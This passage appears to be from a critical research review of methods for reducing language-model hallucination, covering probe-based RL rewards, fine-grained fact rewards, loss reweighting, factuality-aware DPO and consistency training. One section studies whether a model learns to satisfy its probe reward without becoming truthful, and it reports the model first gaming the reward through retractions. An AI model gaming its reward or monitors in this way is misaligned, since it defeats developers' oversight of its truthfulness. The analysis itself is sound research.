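The headline 58% reduction comes from a whole system, in which probes monitor the text and select the best of 32 corrections. The original model, with no RL, achieved more than half of that reduction (31 points) when the probes flagged where to look. On its own, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims. It makes about as many claims overall (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so this part of the improvement doesn't come from saying less.

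When the corrections were kept separate from the text, the SFT model's overall reduction was 9.6%, which Prasad and colleagues describe as more than three times worse than RL. In both SFT results, the parts add up to 1.3 points more than the total. A policy reduction of −1.3% would remove both gaps, so the reported −0.01% is probably a fraction printed as a percentage.

That comparison favours RL in other ways. Prasad and colleagues evaluated one SFT run and three RL runs. The number of SFT steps implies about 176,000 training examples, which matches the number of successful corrections and retractions in their probe data. SFT made two passes over these, for a total of about 350,000 examples, whereas RL used nearly 12 million sampled attempts. The result shows that this SFT recipe did worse than this RL recipe, but not how they would compare with equal amounts of training.

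The main advantage of the probes is cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

### What the finer scores add

To test whether finer rewards help, researchers need to keep the judgments the same and change only where they apply them. Prasad and colleagues didn't compare their reward with one for the whole answer. Wen and colleagues did, and average precision rose each time they made the reward finer.

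| Placement of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Whole answer | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Each sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Each fact | 66.8% | 68.6% |

On HotpotQA, Llama gave 3.6 correct and 1.4 wrong facts per answer after training with the whole-answer reward, and 6.2 correct and 2.1 wrong after training with a reward for each fact. The finer reward let the model say more without losing precision, as better credit assignment should. The Qwen results are harder to interpret, because finer rewards also made that model answer fewer of the biography requests. The finer reward may simply have made Qwen cautious faster, in which case longer training with the whole-answer reward could produce similar results. Wen and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

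Li and Ng's ablation supports the same conclusion. They compared FSPO with two variants of GRPO, one that rewarded only the final answer and one that added the sentence scores to the reward but left the token advantages unchanged. FSPO outperformed both on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. They show these results only as training curves, without a table of final scores, and don't show them for the other two hallucination benchmarks.

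KnowRL's ablation is the strongest evidence against assuming that true reasoning leads to true answers. With a reward for format alone, the DeepSeek 7B model got 74.0% of the SimpleQA questions wrong. Adding the fact score raised this to 80.7%. Adding the answer reward instead, which includes a point for declining, lowered it to 60.7%, and adding both lowered it to 57.7%. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, adding the fact score to the answer reward raised errors from 41.0% to 58.3% and right answers only from 4.0% to 6.7%. When Ren and colleagues kept the fact score but penalised declining, the model got 78.7% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, about as many as before training.

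A model can earn the fact score by stating true things about a subject and then guessing the answer. Reasoning with no checkable facts scores zero, so the fact score doesn't reward a quick admission of ignorance. The fact score may have other uses, since the model trained with both fact and format rewards had the best score on the GPQA science test, at 47.5% compared with 39.4% for the format reward alone.

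All of KnowRL's figures are rather unstable. The fully trained DeepSeek model was wrong on 58.3% of the Chinese questions at a temperature of zero, but on 28.1% when Ren and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6. That gap is larger than most of the differences between training methods.

### When the checker is wrong

Finer-grained rewards require more judgments, and each wrong judgment changes the reward for a particular sentence instead of being averaged into a total. A checker that judges 95% of claims correctly will make at least one mistake in 23% of answers with five claims, and in 96% of answers with 65 claims.

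Changing the checker can matter as much as changing the placement of the reward. When Wen and colleagues used the weaker DeepSeek-V2-Lite to judge Qwen's answers, average precision reached only 64.3%, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared. With Llama, the same judge produced a respectable 66.3%, but correct facts per biography fell from 17.7 to 5.7. Precision alone would have hidden this. In KnowRL, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-72B during training raised the SimpleQA error rate from 57.7% to 64.3%, a bigger change than the three points that the fact score had contributed. (The replacement also judged the final answers, so the fact checks may not be the whole cause.)

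In *Features as Rewards*, RL made Gemma less likely to keep true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. It kept between 29% and 44% of them before training and almost none afterward, because maintaining a claim always earned zero reward, even when the claim was true. When the system inserted corrections, about 15% of the flags were false alarms, which spoiled nearly one true claim per answer. The direct reduction of 13% already accounts for these spoiled claims.

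Some of the damage spreads to later parts of an answer. In an answer about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected one detail and later claimed not to know of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just said. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of derailment in about 3% of answers.

### Can a model learn to satisfy the probe?

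A model trained against a probe might learn to produce activations that score well on the probe without becoming more truthful. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by reading the activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can influence the reward only through the words it writes. It could still learn wording that gets a high score without being more truthful, as it could with any other reward model.

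The evidence so far suggests that the model mostly learned the intended task. Gemini judged the results using web search, independently of the probe's score. It found that the share of correctly flagged false claims that the model fixed rose from 4% to 17% during training, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. These shares should not have risen if the model had only learned to raise the probe's score without correcting errors. But Gemini also labelled the data used to train the probes, so if it makes systematic mistakes, the probes may have learned them and the evaluation would count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked some of Gemini's labels by hand.

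The model first learned to earn reward by retracting false claims rather than fixing them. After 60 steps, it properly retracted about half of the flagged false claims but fixed fewer than 3%, a smaller share than before training. Prasad and colleagues had expected this, since withdrawing a claim is easier than supplying the right one. Their reward included an automatic penalty that grew whenever retractions exceeded 40%, and the share of fixed claims then began to rise.

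In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward instead of the probes, and the trained model hallucinated more. They didn't repeat that run with the final method, but they compared the two signals for choosing among 256 attempts by the untrained model. Choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the flagged false claims, and choosing with Gemma's ratings resolved 22%. The activations apparently contained information about the quality of a correction that Gemma's written ratings didn't capture.

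RLFH carries a similar risk because the model approves its own facts, and Wen and colleagues warn that it could confirm its own errors. In their experiments, however, a judge that changed along with the model did as well as a frozen copy for Qwen (both 66.8%) and slightly better for Llama (68.6% against 67.5%), as scored by a separate model. Neither study rules out problems under heavier training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might make evading the probe easier than learning the task, and the share of fixed claims was still rising when they stopped after 360 steps.

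## Experiments that reweight or filter the supervised loss

Reinforcement learning corrects a model after it has answered. Removing training examples that are likely to teach guessing, or giving them less weight in the supervised loss, takes less compute. Experiments from 2024 support the idea that unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess, and show that relabelling examples containing such facts can prevent this. Most newer weighting schemes are designed for mathematics and code, and their developers measured accuracy but not hallucination. One of these schemes gives the most weight to questions the model gets wrong, which the earlier work suggests removing or relabelling.

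### Unfamiliar facts and the default guess

Schulman and Goldberg argued in 2023 that imitating unfamiliar answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), they found that a model hallucinates more as new facts make up a larger share of its fine-tuning data. *Gradual Learning* (2024), which uses their method of classifying what a model knows, describes research that supports filtering. In that research, fine-tuning on facts the model would probably get right gave better test accuracy than using all the data, reduced overfitting and preserved more of what the model already knew.

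Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a model falls back on when it doesn't know an answer. Their hypothesis is that training teaches it one "blind guess" for all such questions. Let $U$ be the set of unfamiliar training examples, with answers $y_i$. A model that can't tell these questions apart can still lower its loss by choosing

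$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\in U}-\log P(y_i),$$

and the solution is to give each answer the probability with which it occurs in $U$. If half the answers are B and half are C, predicting each with probability 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D gives 1.39.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, with MMLU, a four-option test of school and professional subjects. One copy of the model trained on answers spread evenly over the four letters. Another trained on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both copies did well on new questions about familiar material. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

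The more useful test for hallucination used TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar each question was, the researchers sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then trained three copies of the model. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it was wrong more often as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it also did so on new ones. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they weren't tied to unfamiliar questions, and familiarity made no difference to how often it abstained. Teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions therefore requires putting the "I don't know" labels on questions that are unfamiliar to it.

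Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. This matches the threshold formula, because when abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

These experiments change one thing at a time from a single starting model, so they are good evidence that the labels on unfamiliar examples cause the behaviour. They are weaker evidence for filtering, because Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar examples and did not try removing them. Removing them would take away a bad default without teaching the safe one that relabelling provides, so the model may still guess.

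*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes later work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. An unfamiliar example may therefore introduce a specific error as well as a general habit of guessing. The paper also notes that most earlier studies asked questions without supplying documents and mixed several kinds of knowledge in training, so it tests each kind separately and on different tasks.

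### Reward models guess too

A reward model also has to score claims that are unfamiliar to it. Kang and colleagues found that it gives them scores like those of the unfamiliar examples in its training data, so it overrates them if those scores were mostly high. They argue that overrating does more harm than underrating, because reinforcement learning trains the policy to make more of the overrated claims.

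They compared two reward models for biographies and for plots of books and films. They trained the standard one on answers by GPT-3.5, which could probably give many correct facts that Llama 2 7B could not, so some examples unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B had high scores. They trained the "conservative" one on answers by Llama 2 7B itself, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the unfamiliar examples had low scores. In both cases, the FActScore software checked each answer against retrieved text and gave 2 points for a correct fact and −3 for a false one.

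| Training of Llama 2 7B | Biographies: false facts | Plots: false facts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53% | 55% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard reward model | 47% | 46% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 36% | 20% |

The denominator is the number of facts stated. The two RL models stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward mainly removed false ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative RL model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, getting only the format wrong.

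Caution about unfamiliar claims may not explain the whole difference. The conservative reward model was also trained on text similar to the text it later scored, since both came from versions of Llama 2 7B, and that alone might have made its scores more accurate. Training a reward model on Llama's answers with the unfamiliar, low-scoring ones removed would help separate the two explanations.

### Weighting by the model's uncertainty

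Sorting examples by what a model knows requires sampling its answers to each question. Using the training loss instead takes less computation. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) dropped the examples with the highest loss during training. For instance, if a headline gives a death toll that the article doesn't mention, the model can't predict the number, so its loss is high. According to *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts* (Cha and Lee, 2024), dropping such examples led to more faithful news headlines.

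Cha and Lee replaced the all-or-nothing cut-off with a gradual weight. A frozen copy $g$ of the pretrained model reads each of the $N$ training examples once, before training begins. For example $i$, with $n_i$ tokens in its target text, the weight is

$$w_i=N\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log g(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,y_{i,<j}).$$

The score $s_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens, so $e^{s_i}$ is their geometric mean probability. An example with a mean probability of 0.5 gets five times the weight of one at 0.1. If these were the only two examples, their weights would be 1.67 and 0.33. The other version sets $s_i$ to the negative of the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its predictions at each position, regardless of which token came next. Both versions give less weight to examples on which the model was more uncertain.

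They first checked whether uncertainty identifies unfaithful text, using 24 models and six datasets with hallucination labels. The uncertainty scores of faithful and unfaithful texts differed significantly in 88% to 98% of cases. But uncertainty may still be a poor filter, because the average gap between the two distributions was only 0.27 to 0.39 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. At the best cut-off, the share of unfaithful texts caught would be only about 27 to 39 percentage points higher than the share of faithful ones, so many good examples would lose weight too. Larger models were no better at separating the two, and in the T5 family they were worse.

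The training experiments used T5-small, which has only about 60 million parameters. Two of the three datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and FaithDial, contain conversations in which each reply should stick to a supplied passage. The third, MediQA, contains summaries of health web pages. The table gives Q² scores, where higher means more faithful. Q² generates questions from the model's text, answers them from the source, and checks whether the answers agree.

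| Training | Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | MediQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Loss truncation | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Weights from a faithfulness checker | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Weights from log-probability | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Weights from entropy | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

On the conversations, weighting by uncertainty did at least as well as weighting by a separate model built to detect unfaithful text, and measures of general text quality stayed about as high. The results are averages over five runs, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On MediQA, entropy weighting had no clear benefit and slightly lowered two of the other faithfulness scores, but this is weak evidence because the dataset has only 578 training examples and 45 test examples.

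These scores measure agreement with a supplied text, so they don't show whether a model would make fewer false claims from memory. A model a thousand times larger may also behave differently.

### Token weights for reasoning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) in *On the Generalization of SFT*. DFT cancels the implicit reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in SFT, which favours unlikely examples, by multiplying the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token. If $p_t$ is the probability of the example's $t$-th token,

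$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a fixed number.

SFT pushes up the pre-softmax score of the example's token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, while DFT uses a strength of $p(1-p)$. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 from SFT and 0.0099 from DFT, and a token with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1 and 0.09. SFT therefore pushes the unlikely token about ten times as hard as the likely one, whereas DFT pushes it about a ninth as hard.

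Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ASFT), found that DFT worked well for mathematics but could hurt performance elsewhere. They attribute this to policy drift. DFT gives the most weight to tokens that already have high probability under the model, training raises their probability further, and the model learns from less and less of the data. ASFT adds the penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the DFT loss. The usual KL penalty in RL puts the two models in the opposite order. ASFT's order heavily penalizes the trained model for giving low probability to outputs that were likely under the original model, and it worked better in their medical tests.

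The table shows average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples.

| Training | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Medicine, Llama 2 7B | Code, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| SFT | 16.7% | 33.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 16.8% | 31.0% | not reported |
| DFT | 27.8% | 29.2% | 19.8% |
| ASFT | 28.8% | 42.0% | 27.0% |

In medicine, neither the DFT weights nor the KL penalty helped much alone, but together they raised accuracy by more than 10 points. This interaction is surprising, and it would be good to see another group reproduce it. Zhu and colleagues also report a different medical average for DFT, 26.0%, in another table and don't explain the difference. The KL penalty raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes because it requires keeping a second copy of the model loaded, but a version that trains a small set of added weights needed only 41 gigabytes.

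Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, choose token weights by asking which tokens teach something useful for the rest of the data. A small trial step on a separate batch of examples shows how much the loss on each token of the current example would fall. Call that amount, divided by the step size, $s_t$. To a first approximation, a training step with weights $q_t$ lowers the overall loss in proportion to $\sum_t q_t s_t$. Maximising this while keeping the weights fairly close to equal gives

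$$q_t=\frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

Three tokens with $\tau s_t$ equal to 0, 1 and 2 would get 9%, 24% and 67% of the weight. Concentrating the weight makes training steps more erratic, so VCORE scales the whole update so that the variance of the gradient estimate matches that of equal weighting.

Gong and colleagues tested four models on mathematics, code and general reasoning. VCORE averaged 31.0% overall, DFT 30.0% and SFT 29.0%. Ignoring a random 80% of the tokens gave 28.8%, almost the same as SFT on all of them. This control shows that some large changes to the token weights have little effect. VCORE's advantage was uneven. With Qwen3-32B, the largest model, DFT scored 49.6% on tests outside the training subject and VCORE scored 45.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, DFT reduced both coding scores to zero.

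### More weight for failed questions

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights whole examples by how often the model fails on them. During training, the model tries each question twice, and a verifier checks the answers. If $\hat p$ is the share it gets right, the loss on the expert's worked solution is multiplied by $1-\hat p$. The model trains only on the expert solutions, not on its own attempts. The weight equals the expert solution's reward, which is 1, minus the model's average reward, similar to GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation.

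With Qwen3-4B, the weighted version scored 79.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.4% for SFT, and 32.3% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 27.3%. With the 1.7B model, SFT lowered the MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version reached 57.4%, so 4.2 points of its 5.2-point gain over SFT came from avoiding that drop.

Wen, He and colleagues ran a sensible control to see whether the weights simply reduced the amount of training. They trained the 0.6B model with random loss weights that had the same average as the real ones. It scored 15.2% on GPQA, compared with 20.7% for the real weights. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, probably because many replies contained no usable answer. On MATH-500, the real weights scored 24.0%, the random ones 21.4%, and plain SFT 24.2%. The control would be more convincing on the 4B model, where the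 method clearly helped.

### Should a failed question count for more or less?

Only some of these methods have any evidence about hallucination.

| Method | What it weights | What gets more weight | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation | Examples | Low loss | Faithfulness to a source |
| Entropy or log-probability | Examples | Low uncertainty | Faithfulness to a source |
| DFT and ASFT | Tokens | Tokens the model finds likely | Accuracy |
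| VCORE | Tokens | Tokens that help on other data | Accuracy |
| Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning | Examples | Questions the model fails | Accuracy |

Suppose a model gets a question right 10% of the time. A weight of $p$, in the spirit of the hallucination studies, gives its example 0.1, while a weight of $1-p$ gives it 0.9. For a question with 90% success, the two weights change places. One scheme therefore learns nine times as much from the easy question, and the other nine times as much from the hard one. (With two attempts, the second scheme actually assigns the hard question a weight of 1 with 81% probability, 0.5 with 18% and 0 with 1%, which averages 0.9.)

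The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because $p$ is the probability of a single token in DFT and the success rate on a whole question in Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning. A model can fail a problem nine times out of ten and still assign high probability to nearly every token of the correct solution, given the preceding tokens. A developer could give that solution a high weight and the few unlikely tokens within it a low one.

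A conflict remains for whole examples, and the difference between missing facts and learnable skills might explain it. If the question asks when an obscure person was born, 10% success may mean that the model is choosing among ten plausible years. Training on the example can teach the model that year, but it also teaches the model to answer when it is guessing. If the question is a mathematics problem, 10% success may mean that the model can do every step but rarely puts them together. Training on the solution could help it with other problems too. The solution should therefore get much more weight than the fact, even though the model's success rate is the same on both.

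In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 examples, DFT, which plays down unlikely material, improved mathematics and harmed medical knowledge. The previous explanation alone would predict gains on facts and losses on skills. One reason for the difference may be that the medical tests give credit for every right answer and none for abstaining. To learn new facts, a model has to train on facts it finds unlikely. This may also make it guess more, but accuracy alone doesn't show that.

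The starting model seems to matter as much as the subject. Coding is a skill, but DFT slightly lowered Llama 2 7B's coding score and severely lowered Llama-3.1-8B's. It improved Qwen3-32B's scores on both coding tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that DFT depends on the base model's existing knowledge. The medical result also changed with more data, with DFT scoring 38.1% and SFT 35.7% at 100,000 examples.

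The distinction between facts and skills explains why a success rate is not enough to set a weight, but the choice also depends on whether the developer wants to add knowledge or discourage guessing. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train one model with both $p$ and $1-p$ and then measure hallucination on facts and accuracy on skills.

When the model lacks a fact that an example requires, changing the answer to "I don't know" lets the example keep its full weight. This relabelling is risky for skills. Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning model learned to decline most of the GSM8K math problems it could once solve.

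### Adding truth labels to preference pairs

DPO learns from pairs of answers, and the preferred one may be false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a judge who prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the bare answer "Canberra". Standard DPO would then train the model to favour the false answer.

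Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, it swaps them. It then changes the loss to

$$L_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big],$$

where $m$ is the better answer's log-probability ratio to the reference model minus the worse answer's. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the worse answer is hallucinated and 0 if the labels match. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100.

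The added margin works much like a loss weight. The strength of each training step on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(m-\lambda\Delta h))$. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, this factor at the start ($m=0$) is 0.5 in standard DPO and almost 1 with the margin. At $m=50$, it is 0.007 in standard DPO, which has nearly stopped learning from the pair, but still 0.993 with the margin. F-DPO therefore keeps pushing true and false answers apart for much longer, which also allows more policy drift.

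Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models on 45,000 pairs. The hallucination rate here is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The first three columns of figures use held-out questions from the same collection as the training pairs, and the last two use AlpacaEval.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
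|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, which supports the concern that ordinary preferences reward confident falsehoods. F-DPO had a lower rate than standard DPO in every model on the held-out questions. With Gemma-2-2B, however, its rate was still higher than the base model's, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvement over the base models. Three runs with Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results, so the difference from standard DPO is probably not due to chance.

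Both parts of the method seem to contribute. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the mislabelled pairs lowered standard DPO's rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, adding the margin without swapping lowered it to 3.2%, and doing both lowered it to 0.8%. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are less reliable because the two models have identical results on all three measures for the version without swapping, which looks like a copying error.

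The gains mostly disappear on AlpacaEval. After training, the hallucination rate fell in four cases and rose in three, all by small amounts. Qwen3-8B, which had the most impressive reduction on the held-out questions, went from about 14 hallucinated answers in 805 to about 24. Its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%, and its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00, whereas on the held-out questions its helpfulness had risen from 4.76 to 7.07. Before training, the model hallucinated in 42% of its answers to the held-out questions but under 2% on AlpacaEval, which is odd because both are sets of general requests. Something other than missing knowledge, such as unfinished answers or unsafe requests, may have lowered its original scores on the held-out questions.

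One reason for doubt is that GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers without consulting any documents, and was instructed to count an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable. Some of the false answers were also correct answers that a language model had rewritten to include two or three errors. F-DPO may partly have learned to recognise these rewrites, or to write fuller answers.

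GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, so training could have fitted the model to GPT-4o-mini's preferences. Its scores correlated fairly well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but they didn't measure truth alone. In one printed example, the model trained with standard DPO went along with a request to help bypass an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave that answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, and gave the F-DPO model's partial refusal a 9. Some of the measured drop in hallucination may therefore reflect more refusals.

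TruthfulQA doesn't depend on this judge. On its multiple-choice questions with one correct option, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 37.1%, or to 39.3% when it used only examples with factually correct answers. The small gain from filtering fits Schulman's argument about imitation.

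## Experiments that train for stable answers

Most of the rewards and weights described so far are meant to improve accuracy. Developers can also train against response drift by rewarding a model for giving the same answer when someone repeats a question, rewords it or continues the conversation. In experiments, this training made answers more stable, but a model that answers a repeated question consistently can still change its answer when the question is reworded. Some models also became more stable partly by consistently giving wrong answers.

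### How agreement becomes a reward

Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland use agreement as a reward in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). Their method, Paraphrased Set GRPO (PS-GRPO), is for systems that search for documents before answering. Another model writes $n$ paraphrases of a question, and the model in training writes $g$ answers to each. Let $o_{ij}$ be answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$. Its reward is its average similarity to the answers to all the other paraphrases:

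$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um}).$$

GRPO then makes the answers with above-average similarity more likely. Computing the reward doesn't require a correct answer, so the method also works for open-ended questions. With five paraphrases and six answers to each, one question takes 720 comparisons, so the method can estimate the reward from a random sample of these. It measures similarity with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. BLEU takes little compute, but it would give a high score to "You can close the account online" and "You cannot close the account online".

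Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 60% of the time and Canberra 40%, however the question is worded. If each pair of answers scores 1 when both name the same city and 0 otherwise, "Sydney" gets an average reward of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. In a group of ten answers, six of them "Sydney", each "Sydney" has an advantage of +0.82 and each "Canberra" has an advantage of −1.22. A right-or-wrong reward would produce the same advantages if Sydney were the capital. Training therefore pushes the model towards Sydney. Once the model always answers "Sydney", every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. Agreement has then risen from 0.52 to 1, while accuracy has fallen from 40% to zero.

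When correct answers are available, PS-GRPO can add a second term, making the reward $\alpha\,r_{ij}+\gamma\,\mathrm{Acc}$, where Acc measures how well the answer matches the correct one. "Canberra" receives $0.4\alpha+\gamma$ and "Sydney" receives $0.6\alpha$, so the right answer scores higher if $\gamma$ is more than $0.2\alpha$. But if the model only generates "Sydney" or "Melbourne", neither answer receives an accuracy reward, and the agreement term still reinforces the more common one.

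The paper acknowledges that a model can consistently repeat a wrong answer. It reports that training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B raised agreement on six question sets while preserving or improving accuracy. The reward included the accuracy term for short answers but used agreement alone for long ones.

Part of the drift in these systems comes from the search step. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the documents retrieved for two paraphrases of the same question overlapped by 37% on average. A judge model scored agreement among the untrained Llama's answers at 48%, which rose to 70% when every paraphrase came with the same documents.

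### Equal entropy, different advice

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, to give men and women equally informative answers. The training questions, about jobs and investments, came from public forums, and each had a male and a female version. Every prompt began a new conversation.

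Their reward never compares the advice itself. It uses the Shannon entropy of the text,

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of symbol $v$ in the answer. The "helpfulness" part of the reward rises with entropy, and the "stability" part rises as the entropies of the male and female answers get closer.

| Questions | Training | Male | Female | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
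| Jobs | Before | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | After | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments | Before | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments | After | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level before training. The results for single questions are even weaker, since 3 of the 51 questions had a significant gap before training and 2 did afterward, and chance alone would produce two or three. The average size of the gap fell from 0.027 to 0.015 on job questions and from 0.036 to 0.030 on investment questions. The overall investment gap of 0.21 is larger than the gap on any single investment question in the paper, so the two sets of figures probably come from different answers.

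A larger gap would not have been conclusive either, because texts with equal entropy can have different content. "Choose engineering, not nursing" and "Choose nursing, not engineering" contain the same letters and words, so their entropies are equal. A model that gave the first answer to men and the second to women would receive the full stability reward. Answers that give the same advice in different words can also have different entropies. The helpfulness part has a similar problem, since a false answer can have as much entropy as a true one.

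Comparing the recommended jobs themselves would have been a better test. Prabhune and colleagues describe one case in which the male and female answers became more alike, but they don't measure this across the dataset. They acknowledge that entropy may miss aspects of consistency that users value and that larger models may behave differently. They also leave ordinary paraphrases and longer conversations for future work.

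### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

A logic puzzle with a known answer makes it easier to separate the kinds of stability. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses puzzles that describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model must answer a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version of each puzzle changes some statements to the form "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles their order, without changing the answer.

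Jiang and Zhai trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, in several ways. One copy had SFT on both versions of each puzzle. Another had the same SFT plus a loss that penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two versions. A third had GRPO with a reward based mainly on correctness. All of them trained on other relations, such as arriving earlier or later, so "in front of" and "behind" did not appear in this training. They then measured how often a model gave the same answer when sent the same prompt twice, and how often it gave the same answer to the two versions.

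| Training | Same prompt twice: agree | Two versions: agree | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 57.3% | 33.1% | 24.2% |
| SFT on both versions | 65.1% | 58.0% | 34.6% | 23.4% |
| SFT with consistency loss | 64.2% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 23.8% |
| GRPO, first run | 93.7% | 73.3% | 64.8% | 8.5% |
| GRPO, second run | 89.2% | 67.3% | 61.1% | 6.2% |

The last two columns follow from the agreement and accuracy figures, because average accuracy equals the share of pairs where both answers are right plus half the share where exactly one is right.

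In the first GRPO run, agreement between answers to repeats of the same prompt rose by 29 percentage points, and agreement between answers to two wordings of a prompt rose by 16. The trained model nearly always gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated, but it answered the two wordings differently in more than a quarter of cases.

The improvement was mostly real, since the share of pairs with both answers right nearly doubled, but it did not hold for long puzzles. Training used lines of 16 to 128 people. With 256 or more people, answers to the two versions agreed less often than two independent answers with the same overall share of yeses would.

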